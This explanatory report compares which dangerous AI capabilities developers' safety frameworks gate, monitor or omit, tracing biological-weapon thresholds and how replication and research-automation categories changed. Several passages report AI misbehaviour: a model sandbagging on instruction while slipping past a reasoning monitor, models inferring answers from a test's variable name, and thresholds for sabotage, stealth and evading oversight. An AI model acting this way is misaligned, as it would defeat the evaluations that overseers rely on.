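# Which Dangerous AI Capabilities Developers and Governments Test For, and Which They Leave Out

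## What is a dangerous-capability category, and what follows from listing one?

A dangerous-capability category is a named kind of ability, such as helping to make biological weapons or break into computer systems, that AI developers and governments test for because it could lead to a catastrophe. Developers set out their categories in frontier safety frameworks, which are published documents stating which severe risks a company tests its strongest models for and what it will do if a model reaches a dangerous level. The first came out in September 2023, sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Most such efforts remain voluntary, though the *International AI Safety Report*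 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into law.

Governments also test advanced models, often before their public release. They do this through state bodies called safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had abilities that would help it evade monitoring. Its findings appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. AISI had limited time and did not finish testing the model on long tasks it carries out by itself as an agent.

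Developers and institutes work from a list partly because they don't have time to test for everything. A general-purpose model will answer questions on almost anything, so the range of harms it might contribute to is open-ended, and each serious test takes a lot of work. Researchers had to recruit 36 virologists to learn how well people do on one set of virology questions, and trials with volunteers in a real laboratory can take months to plan and run. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it uses five criteria to choose its main categories. Lesser dangers are also tested, but outside the framework. The Astra card, for example, has results on self-harm, eating disorders and fraud.

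### Biological weapons, from threat model to safeguard

Biological weapons make a good specimen, since OpenAI has published something about every step.

OpenAI begins with a threat model, which describes how a model's ability could lead to a specific harm, including who acts, with what help, and to what effect. Its two threat models for biology are a novice pursuing a known pathogen and an expert pursuing a new one. OpenAI's staff suspect that the novice lacks laboratory skills more than facts, especially tacit knowledge (what people learn by doing and rarely write down) and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. If they are right, an attacker would need patient, tailored help over many steps, so a single harmful answer that slips through matters less than a long series of them. OpenAI has also written three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker,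 but it shows them only to a few trusted outsiders because the details might help someone carry them out.

A capability threshold is the level of ability, based on the threat model, at which stronger safeguards become necessary. OpenAI also has two thresholds. A model reaches High when it gives novices, meaning people with "a basic relevant technical background", enough meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats. The company measures that help against "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Because this baseline predates ChatGPT, the comparison counts all the help that chatbots have added since. If each model were compared only with the previous one, small improvements could add up to a lot of help for novices without any single model reaching the threshold.

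A model reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents in the US Centers for Disease Control's most serious class. It also reaches the threshold if, once connected to laboratory tools, it can make a regulated or new threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI associates High with more frequent attacks of a known kind, and Critical with the possibility of millions of deaths.

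AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that the High threshold leaves "meaningful" help undefined, so it is unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The criticism is fair, and other developers' wording is no more precise. In METR's excerpts, Anthropic's threshold depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and Microsoft's depends on "meaningful uplift". Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. In practice, developers specify numbers in the tests instead.

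Most of those numbers come from question sets, which are cheap enough to run on every model. OpenAI chooses an "indicative threshold" for each set in advance, usually close to the scores of the better human experts. The questions in the four sets relevant to the High threshold are mainly about laboratory work that has gone wrong.

| Question set | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
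|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Troubleshooting of published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Troubleshooting of unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI reports that Astra passed three of the four question sets. It passed the tacit-knowledge set only because OpenAI counts each refusal as a right answer, which raises Astra's score from well below the passing line to well above it. OpenAI does this because it trains its models to refuse some questions of this sort and doesn't want to underestimate what they know. It also thinks two of the sets may have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models.

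For the Critical threshold, OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, with harmless or indirect stand-ins for the dangerous task, and Astra passed none. OpenAI says the pass marks for three of the tests were difficult to set, and it based them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. In an older test that is being phased out, some versions of the model inferred from a variable name in the test's software how many right answers to expect.

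Expert red-teaming is slower and less tidy. Specialists question the model as an attacker might, often at length, and judge whether its answers would really help. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how virologists at the nonprofit, which studies catastrophic biological risks, did this for a later model. SecureBio also used question sets, as well as tests in which the model had to carry out multi-step computing work.

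An uplift trial comes closest to measuring what the High threshold describes, because it tests people as well as models. One group works with an AI model, a control group works without it, and the researchers compare how far each gets. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no bench experience attempted a routine exercise with harmless bacteria. Some had a reasoning model, while the control group had only the internet. Even this kind of trial is a proxy, because the staff of a national laboratory may not resemble the novices in the threat model, and a routine exercise is much simpler than making a weapon.

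Under OpenAI's procedure, the test results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's involvement. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board itself can reverse it.

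Developers have tended to treat a model as having reached a threshold because they could not rule it out. OpenAI executives predicted in June 2025 that coming models would reach High in biology, Fortune (2025) reported, and the following month the company chose to "treat" a new product as High, in the words of its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave the level of help its framework warns about, according to its *System card* (2025). Multiple companies did the same that year, according to Bengio and colleagues. Astra's rating is also precautionary, and OpenAI allows that further laboratory trials could overturn it. A High rating in biology is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. It means that the developer could not show the model to be safely below the threshold, which is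 a sensible reason to add protection but does not establish that a novice could use the model to make a weapon.

The last step is to apply safeguards, which depend on the level a model reaches. At High, OpenAI requires protection against theft of the model and against misuse before outsiders get access. Protection against misuse can mean training the model to refuse, monitoring what users ask and banning those who break the rules, or restricting access to people the company has reason to trust. At Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

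Outside testers sometimes find flaws in safeguards. OpenAI gave SecureBio an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the outer layer of filters switched off. In one test of hazardous requests, the model itself refused only 2.1%, where previous models had refused them all. OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every request, and released the model on November 17, 2026. The versions with full production safeguards had blocked the requests throughout, so the fault was in a backup layer, which would matter if anyone got past the filters.

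### Capability, propensity and harm

A capability is what a model can do when someone elicits its best performance, while a propensity is what it tends to do without such prompting. A harm is actual damage to people or their property, and it depends on much besides the model, including whether anyone wants to cause damage, whether they can get the materials, and whether the police or a software patch stops them in time.

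A model's dangerous capabilities can increase while its tendency to misbehave decreases. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, a sharp rise in capability. It also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as the previous model. According to OpenAI, testers who wanted to study Astra attacking a decoy system had to tell it to attack, because it had little tendency to do so on its own.

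The lists consist mostly of capabilities. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage METR reproduces, requires large developers to describe how they assess whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to define levels of risk in terms of capabilities, and permits them to add propensities. Focusing on capabilities is practical because testers can measure them before release, whereas harm shows up afterwards, when it may be too late. But some harms might come from a model's habits, or from many millions of people using an ordinary model in ordinary ways, and tests before release might not show any unusual capability in these cases.

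Testers also can't keep propensity entirely out of their measurements, because a test of what a model can do assumes that the model is trying. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When testers also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of them for Astra's predecessor. Astra did this on instruction, but OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably detect covert sandbagging by the model.

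### Gated, monitored and absent

Developers can mean very different things when they claim to take a risk seriously. A gated category has a threshold that can delay or restrict a model's development or release. A monitored category has no such threshold, but the developer studies the risk or watches for it after release. For an absent category, the developer sets no threshold and doesn't study or watch for the risk.

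OpenAI gates biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI research automation (AI doing the work of AI researchers). It monitors nuclear weapons and autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, obtain resources and keep running without human help. It calls the monitored risks in its framework Research Categories. Persuasion also counts as monitored because OpenAI studies it and investigates misuse, though it does so outside the framework. AI research automation, which OpenAI gates, was absent from Meta's framework when METR compared the documents in December 2025.

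Monitored risks have no gates of their own, but they can tighten the requirements for gated categories. If a model shows signs of sandbagging, which is a monitored risk, OpenAI may replace its test scores in a gated category with a cautious upper estimate. If a model has already reached High in a gated category, the company calls for a separate report on safeguards against the model's own misbehavior, a requirement it ties to the monitored category of long-range autonomy.

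Developers put people and money into the categories they gate. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that biology takes up pages 7 to 22 of the report on GPT-6.2, including several tests Turner had not seen before. No OpenAI model had yet reached the Critical threshold in biology, but OpenAI held a two-day workshop on it with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists and is writing four further scenarios.

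Listing a category also lets a developer hold up work on a model, as OpenAI did in August 2026. The company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was then unreleased. It paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules, began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, and promised tests by government agencies and outside safety organizations, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was released less than four weeks later with new safeguards, so the category changed the terms of the release but did not delay it for long.

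If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI allows itself to lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. For its Research Categories, the company promises to work out the threat models, develop better tests, and share summaries of its findings where feasible, but it can release models before it has the results.

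## Where did the short list come from?

The three categories that OpenAI now gates all have counterparts among the nine dangerous capabilities that *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al.) described in May 2023. Its 21 authors included staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all published frontier safety frameworks within a year. They also included Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, became independent as METR in December 2023.

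The list has nine entries. Two are cyber-offense and weapons acquisition. Persuasion and manipulation form a single entry, separate from political strategy, which is the planning and social understanding an actor needs to gain political influence. Deception covers telling believable lies and keeping track of what to hide. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of whether people are training it, testing it or using it for real. Self-proliferation is close to what later documents call autonomous replication, but it also covers breaking out of a closed environment and running many other AI systems. The last two entries are long-horizon planning and AI development, which includes greatly speeding up the work of people who build AI.

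The breadth of the list fits the paper's definition of an extreme risk. The definition covers damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It also covers severe disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states or the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments. A model that was very good at political strategy might cause such disruption without killing anyone directly. The paper leaves out structural risks, which depend mostly on how AI interacts with society and the economy, because testing a model reveals less about them.

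Tests already existed for some of the nine capabilities. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. OpenAI and its outside testers had tested GPT-4 on cyber operations and on buying certain chemicals. Google DeepMind was working on tests for manipulation, including a game in which the model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word.

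### The first commitments and frameworks

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the privacy group EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Under the terms in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they would test models more powerful than any then available, with particular attention to five areas:

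- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- cyber capabilities
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including physical ones
- self-replication
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

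The text the companies signed clearly covers only three of the nine capabilities: weapons, cyber-offense and self-proliferation. It also sets no level of ability at which the companies would have to hold a model back. It gives no source for its five areas, so their resemblance to the paper is weak evidence that they came from it, even though three of the signatories employed some of its authors.

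Anthropic (2023) introduced the first gated categories in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on September 19, 2023. The policy named two sources of catastrophe. One was misuse, such as for CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons or cyberattacks. The other was autonomy and replication, because a model that could spread by itself might do great harm without anyone intending it. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and put its current models at level 2. A model would reach level 3, or ASL-3, if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it scored 50% on tasks meant to reveal early signs of autonomous replication. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model got close to ASL-3 before the matching security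 measures were in place.

Anthropic also narrowed the harm that counted to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by an AI model. The definition no longer included disruption of the political order, and a footnote excluded "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role" from the policy, though Anthropic called them important. The company said it had concentrated on the dangers it thought most likely to arise first and for which it expected it could design reasonable tests. A danger could therefore be missing because it seemed remote or hard to test for. AI research automation appeared only in what Anthropic called an early guess about ASL-4.

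Governments took up much the same dangers in November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They expressed particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and the possibility that advanced AI would amplify disinformation. They also warned of deliberate misuse and of losing control of AI systems, but they set no thresholds in the declaration.

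In December, OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework with four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. These four included several of the nine capabilities. OpenAI tested deception as part of persuasion, and it put replication and AI research under model autonomy. It wanted a "relatively compact set" of categories, partly for operational efficiency, and it expected to assign specialists to each. Each category had four levels of risk: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or below in every category, and would develop it further only if that risk was high or below.

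Of the three developers, only OpenAI included persuasion in its first framework. It also promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", since it thought its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and would probably need to grow.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* followed on May 17, 2024, with thresholds in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. It was the first time AI research automation had its own category. A model would reach the lower of that category's two thresholds if it could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, and the higher if it could cheaply automate the whole process. The company left out persuasion, although it had been building tests for manipulation a year earlier. It named as possible additions chemical, radiological and nuclear risks,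 which it was already testing for, and misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against people. The autonomy category covered people misusing a self-replicating model, so the framework had no category for a model that escaped on its own initiative.

A few days later, at the Seoul summit, the sixteen companies that promised frameworks agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The commitments didn't specify which risks, so each company had to choose, and by then it could consult three published lists.

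| Capability in Shevlane and colleagues | White House, July 2023 | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offense | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons acquisition | Biological, chemical, radiological | CBRN | CBRN | Biological only |
| Self-proliferation | Yes | Yes | Within autonomy | Within autonomy |
| AI development | No | Early guess for ASL-4 | Within autonomy | Yes |
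| Persuasion and manipulation | No | No | Yes | No |
| Deception | No | No | Within persuasion | No |
| Long-horizon planning | No | No | Partly, within autonomy | Partly, within autonomy |
| Political strategy | No | No | No | No |
| Situational awareness | No | No | No | No |

Political strategy and situational awareness both dropped out at the first step, and none of the three developers restored either. Anthropic did warn that a misaligned model at ASL-4 might be situationally aware enough to conceal its capabilities during some tests. Replication was in all four documents.

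### How autonomous replication lost its threshold

Within a year of the Seoul summit, Anthropic and OpenAI had both stopped treating replication as a reason to delay a model. Anthropic changed its policy first. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on October 15, turned the replication threshold into a "checkpoint", defined as the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would no longer have to apply them automatically.

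Anthropic described the original threshold as "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it developed a better sense of the threats. It had since decided that the abilities it was testing for, at the levels it had first considered, would not require ASL-3 protection. This is a good reason to raise the threshold, but it doesn't explain why there should be none. Anthropic could have used the higher threshold from its 2023 guess about ASL-4, which described a model that could replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it.

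Anthropic instead promised to update its list of thresholds by the time a model reached the checkpoint. The threshold table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect in April 2026, included sabotage by AI systems but still had no separate entry for replication.

AI research automation moved the other way in the 2024 revision and got a threshold. A model would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic defined the acceleration as two years of average progress in one. It measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the gains from better methods, and estimated past growth by multiplying three yearly rates:

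- 4.2 for computing power
- 2.8 for better algorithms
- 3 for improvements made after the main training

The result is about 35-fold growth a year, so two years' progress in one year would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. The threshold is less exact than it looks because the factor of 3 was an informal estimate.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the new threshold. Automated research could produce advances faster than the company could evaluate them, and it might also give early warning that AI could automate research in other fields. If the first reason is right, the category belongs on the list even though faster research hurts nobody directly, because every other danger could arrive before the tests for it are ready.

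Anthropic also removed the threshold for cyberattacks in the same revision. It listed them among the capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, but it could not yet say what the threshold should be, partly because the same skills help defenders. The company said in a footnote that it didn't yet understand highly persuasive models well enough to include them in its commitments. Of the dangers in its first policy, only CBRN weapons still had a threshold that would automatically trigger stronger safeguards.

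OpenAI had treated replication as a more extreme danger than Anthropic had. Under OpenAI's beta framework, a model would reach critical in autonomy if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction, get past existing security to copy itself elsewhere, or do AI research entirely on its own. In the second version, published in April 2025, OpenAI divided model autonomy into three parts. AI research automation became a gated category called AI Self-improvement, while replication and long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction) became ungated Research Categories.

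OpenAI justified separating self-improvement from replication by arguing that self-improvement was a plausible, new and perhaps irremediable risk, distinct from replication, and needed different tests. It considered the threat models for replication and long-range autonomy not yet mature enough for the scrutiny a gated category receives. The 2023 category had covered both replication and AI research, so either could trigger its threshold. After the split, replication had to qualify by itself and did not. Under the framework, OpenAI would convert replication into a gated category if the ability appeared, so it would be writing thresholds for a danger it had already found.

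Fortune (2025) reported that some people praised the new version for putting more emphasis on threats such as replication. AI Lab Watch was otherwise critical but thought the Research Categories seemed good. The praise is understandable because replication now had its own heading instead of a line inside another category, but the new heading can't stop development of a model as the old line could.

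The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to the demotion. He agreed that replication and self-improvement were different threats, and he accepted a similar demotion of nuclear and radiological weapons. But he thought the claim of immaturity was plainly wrong, because autonomy was advancing quickly and a new benchmark, RepliBench, suggested that models were close to being able to replicate.

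Mowshowitz also rejected the principle behind the decision. OpenAI was asking for a specific, describable path to harm before it would gate an ability, and he thought a policy of "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" was bound to fail against systems that might be more capable than the people planning the defense. He argued that a risk still exists while it is being researched and can't yet be quantified, and that OpenAI could make a qualitative judgment and treat a suspected High capability as High. He proposed reusing the old wording for replication, under which a model would be Critical if it could survive and replicate profitably without being told which methods to use, and High if it needed to be told.

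He made a related complaint that OpenAI no longer explicitly mentioned unknown unknowns. As he saw it, the company had previously treated unidentified dangers as a threat in their own right, but now planned to revise the framework once a new danger became known.

Anthropic's experience gives some support to OpenAI's caution. Anthropic had set a threshold before it understood the threat, and later judged that the threshold would have required protection too early. But it easily corrected that mistake by revising the document before any model had crossed the threshold. A missing threshold is harder to correct in time, because a company may not discover that it needed one until a model already has the ability. Mowshowitz's proposal also did not depend on a finished theory of the threat, since OpenAI had already written the threshold in 2023, when it openly called its levels speculative. By 2025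 OpenAI was giving uncertainty as a reason to have no threshold, whereas in 2023 Anthropic had taken it as a reason to set a provisional one.

### What the developers took from one another

Some of the similarity between the lists was intentional. In the White House commitments, the companies promised to establish or join a forum for developing and adopting shared safety standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that same month. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the UK government, Anthropic said it hoped all frontier developers would adopt such policies.

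The template came from ARC Evals, the team now called METR. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines such a policy as a statement of what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to go on. A forum post, *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, announced that the template included sample language for each component. The template appeared a week after Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic had followed its development and wrote when launching the policy that ARC Evals' framework had "inspired our approach".

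For the most part, this proves that Anthropic took the form of its policy from ARC Evals, which was to name a dangerous level of ability, test for it, and stop if the safeguards aren't ready. The influence went further on replication, because Anthropic developed those tests in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals, who specialized in them. One small group therefore helped shape both the policy and one of the two dangers it covered. ARC Evals had also tested GPT-4 for replication months before OpenAI included it in its own framework. OpenAI may have got the idea from those tests, but no document establishes this.

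OpenAI has acknowledged some borrowing. Its beta framework recognized other organizations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies. In the 2025 version, OpenAI noted that its new Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had partly informed the five criteria it uses to choose categories. Meta's influence matters more for the list than the similarity in reports, because a criterion can remove a danger from the list.

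The Frontier Model Forum is the best-documented channel through which companies could influence one another's choice of categories, though their conversations there aren't public. Anthropic said it based the categories it chose in 2024 partly on conversations with other companies through the Forum, along with commissioned research, expert advice and forecasts. OpenAI also names the Forum as a source of feedback for its risk assessments. Anthropic keeps a confidential list of the specific CBRN capabilities that would lead it to add stronger protections, and in 2024 it planned to share the list with the Forum and with government safety institutes. Sharing that much detail could make companies' tests more similar, as well as their categories.

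Other parts of the frameworks are similar, but the record does not show whether one developer borrowed from another. All three early frameworks tie the timing of tests to growth in effective compute: Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase, OpenAI after every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed for every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also both planned a "safety buffer", so that they would have warning before a model became dangerous. The developers are unlikely to have arrived at all this separately. Yet Google DeepMind named no specific source, crediting only "the broader conversation on Responsible Capability Scaling", which uses the UK government's term for policies of this kind.

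It is less clear whether Anthropic copied Google DeepMind in adding AI research automation. Anthropic added its threshold five months after Google DeepMind made the subject a category, but it had already raised the possibility of such automation in 2023, and Shevlane and colleagues had done so before that. The two companies also gave different reasons. Google DeepMind's main concern was that fast AI research would put powerful systems in the wrong hands, while Anthropic's was that progress would outrun its ability to test for danger.

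OpenAI demoted replication six months after Anthropic did. OpenAI wrote that "updated frameworks from industry peers" had helped it decide how to prioritize categories of risk, and it cited Anthropic's revised policy as its example, so that policy probably influenced the demotion. But the only specific thing OpenAI says it shares with the policy is the format of its reports, and the two companies gave different reasons for demoting replication. OpenAI said the threat model was immature, while Anthropic said the first signs of replication were not dangerous enough to need ASL-3 protection.

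## Which categories does each developer track now?

METR compared twelve developers' frameworks in December 2025. Eleven covered biological weapons, ten covered cyberattack and six covered AI research automation. METR calls these the three most common threat models. Six companies covered all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic, a startup that builds AI for programming.

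Naming a danger is also a smaller commitment than setting a threshold for it. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. The other three belong to the South Korean internet company Naver, the chipmaker NVIDIA, and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses. Naver has conditions for halting a release and NVIDIA has conditions for halting development, but METR does not count either as a capability threshold.

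No Chinese company is among the twelve, although one, Zhipu AI, was among the sixteen that promised a framework in Seoul. METR's counts therefore can't show whether Chinese developers would track the same dangers.

Anthropic and Google have revised their frameworks since METR's comparison. Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4, from July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which succeeds Google DeepMind's 2024 document, is version 3.1, from April. OpenAI still uses the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has the same three gated categories. In a document on how its practices fit new laws, OpenAI (2026) describes that framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

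The table below combines these versions with METR's findings on the other nine companies' frameworks as of December 2025. "Absent" means that a framework leaves a danger out, though the company may study it elsewhere. The two exceptions are cyberattack at Anthropic and persuasion at OpenAI, which the table marks as monitored because those companies study them outside their frameworks.

| Developer | Biological weapons | Cyberattack | AI research automation | Autonomous replication | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation | Discrimination |
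|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Gated | Monitored | Gated | Absent | Monitored | Absent | Absent |
| Google (April 2026) | Gated | Gated | Gated | Absent | Gated | Gated | Absent |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Gated | Gated | Gated | Monitored | Monitored | Monitored | Absent |
| Amazon | Gated | Gated | Gated | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Microsoft | Gated | Gated | Gated | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
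| Magic | Gated | Gated | Gated | Gated | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| xAI | Gated | Gated | Absent | Absent | Gated | Absent | Absent |
| Meta | Gated | Gated | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| G42 | Gated | Gated | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Naver | Monitored | Absent | Absent | Absent | Monitored | Absent | Absent |
| NVIDIA | Monitored | Monitored | Absent | Absent | Absent | Monitored | Monitored |
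| Cohere | Absent | Monitored | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Monitored |

Nine of the twelve companies have a threshold for biological weapons, eight for cyberattacks and six for AI research automation. Only five have thresholds for all three, and Anthropic, which published the first framework, isn't one of them. Autonomous replication was one of the two dangers in Anthropic's original policy, but only Magic now has a separate threshold for it.

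### Where the lists differ

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. Two are for chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and the other for new ones. The third is for AI systems that could commit sabotage from a position of trust, and the fourth is for automated research. There is no threshold for cyber operations, which Anthropic found hard to set in 2024. METR had counted Anthropic among the companies that covered cyberattack because an earlier version of the policy listed cyber operations as a danger to watch.

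The previous version also had thresholds for all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but the current thresholds cover only chemical and biological ones. OpenAI had already moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its monitored risks, and Meta's framework covers only chemical and biological weapons. Of the twelve companies, only Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have thresholds that cover nuclear weapons.

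A model reaches Anthropic's sabotage threshold when people rely on it heavily and give it wide access to sensitive assets, and when it has a "moderate capacity" for pursuing goals by itself and for subterfuge. Anthropic is concerned about irreversible sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. It expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Because the threshold depends partly on how people use a model, the same model could be below it as a public chatbot and above it as a researcher inside Anthropic. The table lists this danger as monitored because Anthropic plans to report on the risk but doesn't promise to hold a model back when it reaches the threshold.

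Google goes further on loss of control. It has a threshold for "stealth and situational awareness", which a model reaches when it is so good at discovering and using relevant facts about its own situation, and at getting around basic oversight, that Google can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. Situational awareness was on the 2023 list of dangers, but none of the first three frameworks had included it.

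A model that has reached this threshold needs a risk assessment before its release and before any internal use that Google considers high-risk. Google can approve the model if its safeguards are good enough or if it is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. Approval on the second basis depends heavily on Google's ability to measure those propensities, which is difficult because the model may detect when it is being tested.

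The threshold belongs to a new lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, which Google introduced in April for harms that would be "significant" but not "severe". Google has another Tracked Capability Level for CBRN weapons. Its main thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels, and a model that reaches one needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, which colleagues or outsiders could assess. OpenAI's Tracked Categories have a similar name but are its gated categories, which carry its strictest requirements.

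Google is also the only one of the twelve to set a threshold for harmful manipulation, though it calls the threshold exploratory and may change it substantially. xAI tracks malicious use and a broad loss-of-control category. METR notes that xAI and Magic, unlike most of the others, rely heavily on quantitative test scores, so xAI and Google may judge the same category on quite different evidence.

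Cohere and NVIDIA have the most unusual lists. Cohere's includes malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure computer code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. NVIDIA's includes cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, but also persuasion and "unlawful discrimination at-scale". NVIDIA decides which categories apply based on a model's abilities, intended use and autonomy. METR explains that both companies emphasize risks in particular areas of use and don't limit their lists to catastrophes, so the lists can cover harms such as those from a biased hiring tool.

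G42, an Emirati technology company, is at the other extreme, with only biological threats and offensive cybersecurity on what it calls an initial list. Meta tracks those two and chemical weapons.

### Three thresholds for AI research automation

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all set thresholds for AI research automation, but they measure it so differently that the same model could exceed one company's threshold and fall well below another's.

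Anthropic has two tests, and passing either is enough. The first is whether its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second, "dramatic acceleration", requires AI's overall capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. Anthropic compares the new rate with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and progress must seem likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

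As in the 2024 version, doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's new example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would require an 81-fold gain in one year. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which doesn't necessarily double progress.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified the test further. Under the new wording, a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up progress but other things, such as a shortage of new ideas, slow it down by about the same amount, because the two effects could go on canceling out. The threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and Anthropic admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

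Anthropic has often rewritten the threshold, which makes that admission easy to believe. The company also had a lower threshold, for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this lower threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than the company would like. A complete rewrite of the policy took effect two weeks later, and the current version has no entry-level threshold.

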